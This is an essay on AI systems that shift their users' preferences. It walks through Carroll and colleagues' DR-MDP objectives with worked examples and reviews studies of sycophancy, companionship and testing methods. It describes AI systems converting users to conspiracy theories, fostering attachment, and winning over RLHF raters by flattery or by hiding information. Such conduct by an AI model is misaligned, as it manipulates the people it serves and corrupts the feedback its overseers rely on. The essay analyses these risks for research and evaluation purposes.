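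People have also predicted moral changes by thinking about what a technology would make easier. Swierstra mentions that religious authorities in the Netherlands warned that the contraceptive pill would loosen sexual morals, and he thinks nobody could now deny that sexual morality changed. The authorities foresaw the direction of the change, though many people today welcome it and the pill may have been only part of the cause. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that the alphabet will make memory superfluous, and most people do memorise less than Homer's reciters did. But these warnings included no dates or quantities, so they would have been hard to prove wrong. We also tend to remember the warnings that came true.

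Philosophers have tried to make this kind of thinking more careful by writing technomoral scenarios. The writer describes the moral rules people follow now, introduces the technology, works out who would object and how others would answer, and imagines how they might settle the dispute. That settlement is the starting point for the next round. Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink wrote one in 2009 about a pill for obesity.

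Scenario writers usually aim to widen people's imagination rather than to be right, and nobody seems to have systematically counted how often their scenarios come true. The obesity pill scenario would be a good one to check first. Millions of people have since taken effective weight-loss drugs, so someone could compare the imagined disputes with the real ones.

In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), John Danaher makes a more ambitious proposal, a systematic study of the values that future societies might hold. Researchers would map the range of possible values and ask which conditions would push a society towards each. In his example, people's values depend partly on whether their society relies mainly on the intelligence of individuals, of groups working together, or of machines. The proposal is a useful corrective for anyone who assumes that today's values are final. It has no record of success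 yet, since it concerns the coming decades and Danaher doesn't offer precise predictions.

So the method with the best evidence depends on people who have already had the experience, and the methods that don't need them have hardly been tested.

### When nobody has had the experience

Suppose a company develops an AI that can speak to Ruth in her late mother's voice, remembers everything her mother ever wrote, and gives opinions on Ruth's new boyfriend. If nobody has used such an AI before, the company has no earlier users to question and no data on how often users' wants changed. It could ask widows who reread old letters, or people who have used cruder chatbots based on the dead. Those comparisons are useful, but the company would be guessing which differences between these people's experiences and Ruth's mattered.

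It could also ask Ruth, but she would be using her present tastes to judge an experience she couldn't imagine, without knowing what she would use it for or how her family would react.

Once the product is on sale, its first customers will know what using it is like, but they will be unusual. Suppose 5% of people sign up in the first year, mostly because they are coping well and are curious, and 80% of them say it has helped them to grieve. The company can learn little from that figure about a man who signs up in the fifth year because he can't get out of bed. By the time it hears from enough people like him, the product will be hard to change, as Collingridge described.

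Developers could try simulating users instead, by having a language model play a bereaved customer over a thousand simulated evenings. This is cheap and harms nobody. But Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out that such simulations can't reveal risks that are absent from the model's training data. A model trained on writing by people who never had the product can recombine what they wrote about grief, but it has no information about how the product changes people. Mitchell and colleagues add that current simulators mostly cover only a few conversations and tend to produce unrealistic stories when run for longer.

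### Why studies lag behind the models

Ordinary AI systems already have hundreds of millions of users, so researchers can at least question people with experience, but the systems keep changing. Suh, Hadley and Saha published their one-year follow-up in 2026, but it concerned people who had done the daily AI task in the summer of 2024. More funding could not have made the study much quicker, because the researchers had to wait a year to see which effects lasted that long.

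Suppose a team spends three months recruiting participants, has them use an AI for six months, waits another twelve, and then takes six to analyse and publish the results. The study takes 27 months in total, so a developer that replaces its model every six months will have done so four times by the time the results are published.

Researchers mostly run short studies, which give results sooner but miss changes that take longer to appear. Mitchell and colleagues say that controlled studies of AI users typically last weeks. Records of real conversations could cover years, but companies keep most of them private. Even a researcher with full access would find it hard to tell whether the AI had changed someone or whether the person had started using it differently for another reason, such as a failing marriage.

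Results from older models can still be useful. If Ruth prefers the AI because it is available at two in the morning and never loses patience, a study of the 2024 models should tell us a good deal about later ones, which share those traits. Shi and colleagues ran their short experiment with two models from different companies, several months apart, which is a sensible way to check whether a finding carries over. But if a new model can call Ruth when she has gone quiet, or arrange her evenings with Tom, studies of the older models won't have measured how that affects her.

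## Which preferences should count

Suppose the developers of Ruth's AI had a perfect forecast and knew that in the fifth week she would prefer the AI to Tom and be glad of it. They would still have to choose between serving the preferences she has when she downloads the AI and the ones she will have later. Carroll and colleagues examine this choice by assuming that developers know every way a person's preferences could change, and then asking what the AI should aim for.

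### A model in which people can change

Engineers often describe step-by-step decisions with a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the AI takes an action, the action affects the world's next state, and a reward function gives the step a score. The AI's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score.

In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, the reward function can change too. The model has five parts:

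M = (S, Θ, A, T, Rθ)

S is the set of possible states of the world and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of mental states the person could come to be in, and Rθ is the reward function she has in mental state θ. T gives the probability of what happens next:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the chance that the world moves from state s to s′ and the person from mental state θ to θ′ if the AI takes action a. In Ruth's case, s could be whether Tom is free this evening, θ whether she would rather talk to him, and a the AI's next message. Because θ′ depends on a, the message can change what she wants.

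Each reward function scores every step, including steps the person takes in a different mental state. In the first week, for example, Ruth already has an opinion about how she should spend her evenings in the fifth week. If one policy is best according to every reward function she could have, the AI should presumably follow it. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

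Developers could treat Ruth's mental state as one more fact about the world and use a single reward function that takes it into account. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once developers have decided how to score a whole sequence of events. Deciding how to score it is the hard part, and rewriting the model doesn't help with that.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him conspiracy theories makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his old self. His two sets of preferences score the AI's actions like this:

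| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original preferences | −100 | +10 |
| Changed preferences | +100 | −100 |

Over three steps, constant exposure scores −300 by Bob's original preferences and +300 by his changed ones. Doing nothing scores +30 by his original preferences and −300 by his changed ones. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

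Now let the AI add up the scores Bob would give at the time, starting from his original preferences:

| Steps | Conspiracy theories every time | Nothing every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

Any mixture of the two actions does worse than the better action alone. An AI that plans one or two steps ahead will therefore not try to change Bob, while one that plans three or more will convert him, because his later approval outweighs his initial objection.

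If Bob knew how long the effects would last, he would surely set his first score below −100. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and Carroll and colleagues see no natural point at which these adjustments would end.

A better objection is that Bob may only have acquired false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues let θ include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate them. If Bob wants more conspiracy theories only because he wrongly thinks they are true, his new preference is a derived one. Developers could then score every step by what he would want if he had correct beliefs, an option Carroll and colleagues mention. Cases in which the person has made no factual mistake are harder.

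### The reluctant poet

In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has one greatest ambition, which is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

An AI that served only Derek's initial preferences would get him writing, which would turn him into someone who doesn't want to write. Each further step as a poet would then score −10 by his new preferences. The AI would cause this change even though it ignores changes in his preferences and doesn't aim at them, because living the life he initially wanted changes him.

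If Derek tries poetry for a year and can then stop, it's reasonable to think the AI does him no wrong, since he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy. But to serve his initial preferences fully, the AI would have to keep urging him back to his desk for as long as the model runs, however miserable he was.

### Eight possible aims

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have in a DR-MDP. The table shows the best policy under each, assuming that Bob and Derek start with their original preferences:

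| Objective | Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The ones he has at each step | Convert him, given three steps or more | Leave him alone |
| Final | The ones he has at the end | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial | The ones he has at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts | The ones he would have had at each step without the AI | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
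| Constrained real-time | The ones he has at each step, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The ones he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged | One set that the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

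The real-time objective lets the person living through each moment judge it, which seems fair but rewards an AI for turning people into ones who give high scores. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks come close to this objective, since a click reflects what someone wants at the time. Suppose a man originally gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, but after being influenced he gives them 25 and 20. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing him first and then leaving him alone scores 0 + 25 = 25. The AI would therefore influence him, even though he prefers being left alone both before and after the change.

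A defender could say that the man is happier afterwards, as someone might be after treatment for depression. That would be a good reply if the two sets of scores were on the same scale. If they aren't, the 25 may mean only that the man scores more generously after the change.

Under the final objective, the person judges everything in hindsight. People often do judge better in hindsight, but here the AI can influence the preferences they will judge with. With Bob, this takes one step: if the AI shows him conspiracy theories, he will score that choice +100, while if it does nothing, he will score doing nothing +10. With Derek, the AI encourages him until the last step and then stops, so that his old ambition returns in time for him to approve of his years as a poet.

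Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater reads a whole answer before judging it, so training can favour answers that win the rater over by flattery or by hiding information. The comparison is loose because it treats each new word as a chance to change the rater's mind, and because the rater being influenced may never use the AI.

The initial objective scores the AI by the preferences its user starts with, so the AI can't improve its score by changing them. But it risks locking those preferences in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers by chance. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he will give the same answer if the AI has kept him from changing.

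Carroll and colleagues also imagine a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whichever job they do. A player who likes only delivering plates considers putting an onion in a pot. A robot serving her initial preferences would block her way to the onions, because she might come to like doing it.

The natural-shifts objective allows for growth by counting the preferences that people would have developed on their own. For Ruth, those are her preferences in the no-tool baseline, which nobody can observe directly. The objective doesn't protect Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the AI, so under this objective the AI should still push him to fulfil it. It also excludes improvements that only the AI could bring about. For example, if Ruth would never have come to love opera on her own, her love of opera doesn't count.

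Developers can protect both men by using the constrained real-time objective, which forbids the AI to change how anyone's preferences develop. But this would also rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that satisfies the constraint is to do nothing.

### Bob's numbers with a different story

Under the privileged objective, the developer decides which preferences are right and serves those. This works well if the developer chooses well. To show how hard that is, Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers as Bob's.

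Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would give her energy, or leave her alone. While tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores them at +100 and −100, even for times when she is tired.

Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob. A rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action must treat the two cases alike, so anyone who thinks they differ needs information that isn't in the model. One could instead argue that the AI should respect Diana's wish to be left alone, in which case the same rule can serve both.

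### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, avoids choosing between selves. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as high as doing nothing:

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(doing nothing), for every θ in Θ

EUθ is the expected total score under reward function θ. From the policies that pass, the AI picks one where any change that raises one self's score lowers another's. It never has to add different selves' scores together, so the scores needn't be on the same scale.

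This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. A Taylor who became a cook would prefer that the AI had encouraged cooking, and a Taylor who became a teacher would prefer that it had encouraged teaching, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. But all three selves, including the undecided one, agree that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage Taylor towards either career.

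Bob's selves agree on much less. Each time the AI shows him a conspiracy theory, the total falls as measured by his original preferences, so the AI is not allowed to show him any. That leaves doing nothing as the only policy, and Carroll and colleagues accept that this will often happen.

ParetoUD also gives a veto to people who will never exist. If an AI could turn Ruth into someone who hates all music, that imaginary Ruth can veto the real Ruth's opera lessons, even if the AI doesn't intend to make that change. A more persuasive AI could create more such people, each with a veto, so ParetoUD might allow it to do less.

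### How far ahead the AI should plan

Since Bob is safe from an AI that looks only one or two steps ahead, developers might try to keep their systems short-sighted, which is the idea behind the myopic objective. This fails when influencing the user raises the system's score immediately. In one of the paper's examples, a misleading headline gets a high score at once but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A short-sighted system will choose the headline, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

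A longer horizon gives an AI time for influence that takes many steps, such as teaching a difficult idea or forming a habit. It also gives the AI more time to make up for an unwelcome start, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues study the real-time objective in a simple setting where a person has two possible reward functions, can't change back, and nothing happens by chance. They prove that if the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change them, however small the difference.

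Another of their examples shows that influence can be worthwhile over medium horizons but not over short or long ones. In a version about Ruth, the AI decides on the first evening whether to draw her in, then sticks to its decision. If it leaves her alone, every evening scores 1. If it draws her in, the first two evenings score −10 each, the third scores 9, and each later evening scores one less than the one before.

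| Evenings planned | Draw her in | Leave her alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

An AI that plans between 6 and 15 evenings ahead will draw Ruth in. Developers could prevent this by choosing a horizon of 5 or 16 evenings, if they knew these numbers, but either choice could make another kind of influence worthwhile. A recommendation system with a longer horizon might stop promoting clickbait and learn to addict its users instead.

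Developers may also be wrong about how short-sighted a system is. In 2016, YouTube's system chose one video at a time, but it did so by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session, so its target already depended on what came later. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are good enough, its choices will approach those of a system that plans the whole session.

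### Whether there is a best answer

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive best policy when preferences change. Developers would then have to choose between a cautious AI that often does nothing and a more useful one that relies on contested judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

The failure of eight objectives doesn't prove that every other objective would fail. Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples to prove that each of the eight can go wrong, but they don't estimate how often it would. Pettigrew's weighted average is another candidate, though someone would have to choose the weights. The comparison of Bob and Diana is a stronger argument because it applies to any objective based only on scores and the effects of actions. It doesn't rule out objectives that use other information, such as what the user asked for or how the change came about.

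The DR-MDP's reward functions score what the AI does and how the world changes, but they leave out the change from one set of preferences to another, which seems particularly important. Ruth may only slightly dislike an evening with the AI and still strongly object to becoming someone who prefers the AI to Tom. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting people score changes in themselves directly.

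They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences count. A friend who drags Diana out for a run doesn't first work out which of her preferences should count. But Diana can argue with her friend, and if he misjudges her, he annoys only one person. If a company builds the same trade-off into an AI and gets it wrong, the mistake affects millions of users. If Wei Dai is right, the AI may also find ways of influencing people that they can't resist. Developers can accept that there is no perfect answer, but they need more evidence than a friend does before they call a trade-off acceptable.

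### Disagreement inside one person

Some later work suggests that conflicts between a person's selves would exist even without an AI. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The same difficulty can arise with one person's past, present and future rankings:

| Self | First | Second | Third |
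| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past Ruth | Tom | Sister | AI |
| Present Ruth | AI | Tom | Sister |
| Future Ruth | Sister | AI | Tom |

Two of the three prefer Tom to her sister, two prefer her sister to the AI, and two prefer the AI to Tom. An AI that followed the majority would keep switching between the three options without settling on one.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) applies Arrow's theorem to the competing influences inside one person, and treats the result as much less shocking there than in elections. People change their minds, fail to follow through on earlier choices, and choose differently when someone describes the options differently. If that's right, an AI would be wrong to expect consistent instructions from Ruth.

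Ordinary impatience is enough to make a person's earlier and later selves disagree. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that successive selves can all agree only if each values past consumption more than present consumption, and more the further back it lies. Suppose that at 30, Ruth considers a holiday at 32 worth 0.81 times as much as one now. To rank whole lives the same way, Ruth at 32 would have to consider the holiday she took at 30 worth 1/0.81, or about 1.23, times as much as one now. Few people think like that, so her selves can disagree even if her tastes never change and no AI has influenced her.

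An AI makes it harder to decide which of a user's preferences should count, because it can influence who the user becomes. It can therefore affect the preferences by which its own actions will later be judged.

### Looking beyond the scores

Kanwal and Tran think that DR-MDPs leave open what alignment should mean, and that AI systems can't avoid influencing people. They propose a limit on how far an AI may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline policy. This is a more permissive version of the constrained real-time objective, which sets that limit at zero. It would let a tutor do some good. But the limit depends only on the size of the shift, so Diana's new energy might use up as much of it as Bob's conspiracy theories.

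Developers could also ask why the preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers whether an AI should follow people's latest moral preferences, their earlier ones or a combination, and says the answer depends on why they differ. If people thought carefully at first but later no longer considered all the information, their earlier answers are the better guide. If their preferences became better formed over time, the later answers are better. If they are still working out what they think, developers should keep asking them.

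This advice is sensible for Ruth's conflicting instructions in the first and fifth weeks, but it would be hard to follow if she had thought equally carefully both times, or if the conversations with the AI had changed how she thinks. It also requires a view about which changes are legitimate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Carroll, go further and reject the idea that AI should be aligned to changing preferences. They think a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant, by standards that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. This can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though the numbers are the same, because the two systems have different roles. If Diana signed up with a trainer, encouraging her when she is tired is part of the trainer's job, but nobody asked Bob's AI to change his view of the world.

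The proposal is attractive because people already judge doctors, teachers and friends this way. It is less helpful for new roles. People haven't agreed on what a good AI confidant should do when its user starts to prefer it to her friends, and those who have confided in one for years may set the standard differently from those who haven't. Because the standards can change along with the users, people negotiating them may again have to decide whose verdict counts.

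Another approach gives more weight to preferences that people can still revise. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes between satisfying a preference that a system has induced and helping someone flourish through commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. An AI could carry out a person's stated goal perfectly while making that goal increasingly hard for her to change. By this standard, the AI may help Derek try poetry, but it shouldn't keep pushing him back to it once he wants to stop. The standard is less helpful for choices like having children or learning a language, which people can't undo and often shouldn't want to undo.

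All eight objectives depend only on the preferences of the user's past, present and possible future selves. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that the present user's preferences can't be the only source of an AI's objectives, partly because a request may affect other people or public safety. Bob's family may have to live with his conspiracy theories, but his DR-MDP doesn't count their preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to the combined preferences of a group, which would include Bob's family but would also require a way to combine everyone's preferences. In Ruth's DR-MDP, Tom is only part of the state of the world, so an AI could follow a policy that every possible Ruth approves of even if it makes Tom lose a friend.

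## How to test a system that changes its users

The developers need to know whether their AI is changing Ruth's preferences, whichever of those preferences they decide to serve. Asking her every month how satisfied she is wouldn't tell them, because she would answer based on whatever preferences she had by then.

### Why satisfaction scores mislead

The 28-day trial by Shi and colleagues shows how large the resulting error can be. Imagine two crude systems that never change. One always offers AI support, and the other always refers people to a human. Count a system as suiting someone if it offers an option she would choose for personal matters. Among the people who talked to ChatGPT about personal topics, the scores would have been:

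| System | Suits on day 1 | Suits on day 28 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always offers AI support | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points |
| Always refers people to a human | 82.6% | 72.3% | −10.3 points |

A developer who saw only these scores would think the first system had improved and the second had got worse, although only the users had changed. The second system's lead would have fallen from 51.0 points to 29.1.

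Users' ratings of an AI can also fall while they grow more attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship with the user, for instance by joking and claiming to have feelings, and to make others cold and formal. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people with these versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want their AI more while liking it less.

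This is hard to explain by people finding the AI more useful, because they rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others. A follower of Stigler and Becker could answer that these versions made it easier to feel understood, since they scored 10 points higher on that measure. But that advantage shrank over the month, while the difference in sadness grew.

### Building a better test

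A company that wants to know how its AI changes what people like Ruth want should ask them what they want before they first use it. If it asks only afterwards and 43% choose AI, those people may have wanted AI all along and signed up for that reason.

A test should ask users the same question each time. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of flattery, the opening survey asked about seeking advice from "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the participant's own chatbot. The researchers left the opening answer out of their main analysis because the two questions measured different things.

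News about AI that month could still explain a change, so the company needs a comparison group, as in the research on the pill. In the 28-day trial, the people who discussed non-personal topics can serve as one. The share of them choosing AI fell from 20.2% to 19.0%, and subtracting this change from the personal group's gives:

(43.2 − 31.6) − (19.0 − 20.2) = 11.6 + 1.2 = 12.8 points

This estimates the effect of a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT compared with a month of non-personal ones. It isn't the effect of having ChatGPT, because both groups had it. To see what is missing, imagine that the trial had included a group without AI:

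| Change in the group without AI | Effect of personal conversations | Effect of non-personal conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Down 5 points | +16.6 | +3.8 |
| None | +11.6 | −1.2 |
| Up 3 points | +8.6 | −4.2 |

The two effects differ by 12.8 points in every row, so the trial can't show which row is right. Its result could help a developer decide whether the AI should bring up personal topics, but not whether to release the AI.

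A group without AI helps only if researchers ask it the right questions. Ibrahim and colleagues had such a group, but didn't ask it the weekly question about whether people preferred advice from an AI or from other people. Kirk and colleagues came closer by recruiting another 1,506 people, who had one conversation and answered the final survey a month later. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

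Ruth might also choose the AI because she has just had a pleasant conversation with it. Waiting before asking her helps to rule this out. Kirk and colleagues found that, a month after a single conversation, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to people's wish for AI companionship. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that the effects of deliberate persuasion can last two weeks, though only 47 people completed the follow-up.

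If Ruth keeps using the AI during the delay, the company can't tell a lasting change from one that each conversation renews. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a proposal for studying emotional support from AI, therefore recommends including periods without the system and recording whether people turn to other humans. The company shouldn't rely on a survey taken just as access ends. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness about conversations ending rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Asking again several weeks later would show whether they still missed the AI.

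Another possibility is that Ruth's evenings have simply got better. The company can check by describing two possible months to her, one spent mostly with the AI and one mostly with Tom, and having her score both descriptions before and after use. She might answer like this:

| Description | Score before use | Score after use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A month mostly with the AI | 4 | 7 |
| A month mostly with Tom | 8 | 6 |

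The descriptions haven't changed, so better evenings can't explain the new scores. An ordinary satisfaction survey would have recorded only the 7, and the company would have missed that Ruth originally preferred the other month by a wide margin. If a comparison group scores the same descriptions twice, the company can also see how much people's answers change without the AI.

Ruth may still have changed only her opinion of the AI, or become better at using it. To rule out these explanations, the company should ask about choices that don't involve the AI, such as how frank she wants her doctor to be. Her satisfaction with other people is also a useful measure. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used the neutral AI felt less understood by it than by other people, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. With the sycophantic AI, the gap was only 0.13 points. People with a smaller gap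 tended to be less satisfied with other people, and the gap statistically accounted for 41% of the sycophantic AI's effect on that satisfaction. This fits the idea that people had begun to judge their friends by the AI's standard. But the experimenters didn't control the gap directly, so something else may have caused both the smaller gap and the lower satisfaction.

All these measures rely on what people report. Kirk and colleagues added a small test of behaviour by letting participants stay longer at the end of the study to say goodbye to their AI. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had used it once. Some of them may have done it only out of politeness. For Ruth, a more informative measure would be how often she rings Tom, which the company should record only with her consent.

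### Estimating the change before release

A trial may change its participants before anyone knows whether the change is acceptable. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose predicting the change from past records instead. Their method is for recommender systems, which choose items such as videos to show people.

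They represent a person's preferences, u, and an item's features, x, as lists of numbers. To get the item's value to that person, they multiply the matching numbers and add the results. If Ruth's preferences are 3 for comedy and 1 for politics, a video with 1 unit of comedy and 2 of politics is worth 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 to her.

Nobody can observe u directly, so Carroll and colleagues assume a rule, much like the Boltzmann formula, for how preferences lead to choices. They then train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people picked. The network estimates a person's current preferences from her history. Training adjusts the network until those estimates, combined with the rule, predict her next choice well.

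To test a new recommender, researchers let it choose items for a simulated Ruth. The network predicts which one she picks, they add that choice to her history, and the network re-estimates her preferences. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how the recommender would change her preferences.

They then compare the forecast with changes they consider safe. One comparison assumes that Ruth keeps her initial preferences. The other uses the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random, which roughly approximates having no recommender. Suppose a video is worth 8 to her under the preferences the new recommender gives her and 3 under those she would have developed with random items. The gap of 5 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm.

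Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because only there could they know the true preferences. They scored each recommender's choices in three ways:

| Recommender | By users' preferences at the time | By their initial preferences | By preferences developed with random items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans further ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
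| Plans further ahead, with a penalty for unsafe changes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that plans ahead without a penalty scores best on users' preferences at the time and worst on the other two measures. Adding the penalty lowers the first score by about 30% but greatly improves the other two.

The researchers calculated these scores with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked, which no company has of real users. They also tried training and scoring recommenders with the neural network alone. The network still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, and its prediction for the penalised one was close, with a total of 15.15 across the three measures against a true total of 15.52. But for the unpenalised recommender, which a developer would most need to catch, it predicted 7.17 when the true total was 3.36.

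Even for an ordinary new recommender, the network has to predict how people will respond to sequences of items that no earlier system has shown them. Carroll and colleagues think this may work if the records come from many different recommenders. It is much less likely to work for a capability unlike anything in the records. For example, if an AI can phone Ruth in the evening, its effects depend on whether she answers, how long she talks and whether she starts waiting for the call, and records of typed conversations don't show any of this.

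The baseline is also harder to transfer. Showing random videos is an acceptable substitute for having no recommender, but we would learn nothing about life without a confidant from one that gave random replies. The method is most promising for changes to a product people already use, such as a new way of ranking videos. Even there, Carroll and colleagues expect real people to be more complicated than their simulated users, partly because people's beliefs about the world also affect what they want.

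### What developers measure now

Mitchell and colleagues say that alignment researchers have so far concentrated on risks visible at a single point in time. A developer may learn little from one mention of depressive thoughts, but mentions that become more frequent over several months are a warning. A test that looks at each conversation separately would miss this trend. Kirk and colleagues similarly criticize training for typically using preferences from single conversations, when a relationship-seeking AI is most appealing.

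OpenAI's 28-day trial and Google DeepMind's five-day study followed users for longer, but neither included a group without AI.

A system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model, would be a natural place to report changes in users. For the results to be useful, the developer would question the same people before and after they used the model, and state how long they used it and whom it compared them with. Mitchell and colleagues criticize the field as a whole, so their criticism doesn't show what any particular company measures before a release.

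Developers could track users more cheaply by having a language model estimate people's values from what they type. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are weak unless researchers validate them properly. Estimates for people who use AI carry a particular risk, because the model could mistake phrases they borrowed from the AI for new values. Rahman and colleagues found that when people wrote advice, they reused words and ideas from their own conversations with the AI.

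### What a good trial would still miss

Even a well-run trial can miss a change that spreads from users to everyone else. Imagine that a firm gives an AI secretary to a randomly chosen half of its staff. At the start, 30% of each half think considerate people answer messages at night. A year later, 60% of the users think so, and so do 55% of the others, who have been getting the users' messages at night. Comparing the two halves gives an effect of 5 points, although opinion has moved by 30 points among the users and 25 among the others. Researchers could assign whole firms to have the AI or not, but they would need many firms and would still miss a change across the whole country. It would also take decades to learn what the next generation believed.

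Comparison groups that don't use AI are also becoming harder to find. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial. If AI shifts preferences by 12 points but a third of the comparison group uses it as much as the treatment group does, the measured shift will be only 8 points. Once everyone uses it that much, there will be no measured difference, however large the effect. Researchers could still compare one version of an AI with another, but they could no longer compare people who use AI with people who don't.

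A trial can show that Ruth gave a month with the AI a 4 before using it and a 7 afterwards, but it can't show which score the AI should serve. To decide that, the company has to choose among objectives like the eight that Carroll and colleagues later compared.

### Precautions and what they cost

A company that can't wait for all the evidence could release its AI in stages and choose at random who gets it first. The people still waiting would provide the no-tool baseline. *Beyond Feeling Better* suggests deciding after each round of evaluation whether to deploy, revise or halt. A large company could detect quite small changes this way, because it could include more people than all but a few academic trials could recruit. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 3,800 people in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 33% in the share who choose AI, and about 33,000 to detect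 a rise to 31%.

The main drawback is delay. With four stages of six months each, the last group would wait 18 months, and some of them might have nobody else to talk to. A competitor might release a similar AI in the meantime, which would spoil the comparison. And a small first stage can't reveal norms that form only when most people have the tool.

A release is reversible if the company can withdraw the AI when things turn out badly. The company would have to keep the old version running and stop other services from depending on the new one. That is expensive, and it rules out some of the most useful features, such as letting the AI run a clinic's appointments. Withdrawal can also hurt people. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of users who were distressed when AI companions broke down or changed. Taking the tool away also may not restore what people wanted before, as the long history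 of the plough suggests.

Asking people every few months what they want is cheaper, and it stops the AI from serving preferences they have given up. But Kanwal and Tran point out that asking can itself shape preferences. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. Ruth may express different preferences if she is asked whether she still enjoys confiding in the AI than if she is asked whether she would like to see more of Tom.

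Regular questions also don't prevent unwanted change, because the company replaces Ruth's old answer with her new one. It could keep both and show her what she said in the first week. That would let her notice a gradual change, though some people might then stick to their old answer to seem consistent.

Users could also limit how the AI may influence them, as Ruth did with her early rule about sending her back to Tom. But this requires thinking ahead, and many people will never open the settings. Others may choose a flattering AI, as more than half of participants did when Ibrahim and colleagues offered them three styles. The researchers concluded that offering a choice of style is unlikely to be enough.

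A limit does little good if Ruth can remove it the moment it becomes inconvenient. The company could make her wait a week to loosen it but let her tighten it immediately. This would also delay someone who had changed her mind for good reasons, but only by a week.

None of these precautions is worth much trouble for a tool that looks up train times. But for an AI that people confide in every night, a random staged release is probably worth the delay, even if the company also adopts the others, because once everybody has the AI, researchers can no longer compare its users with people still waiting for it.
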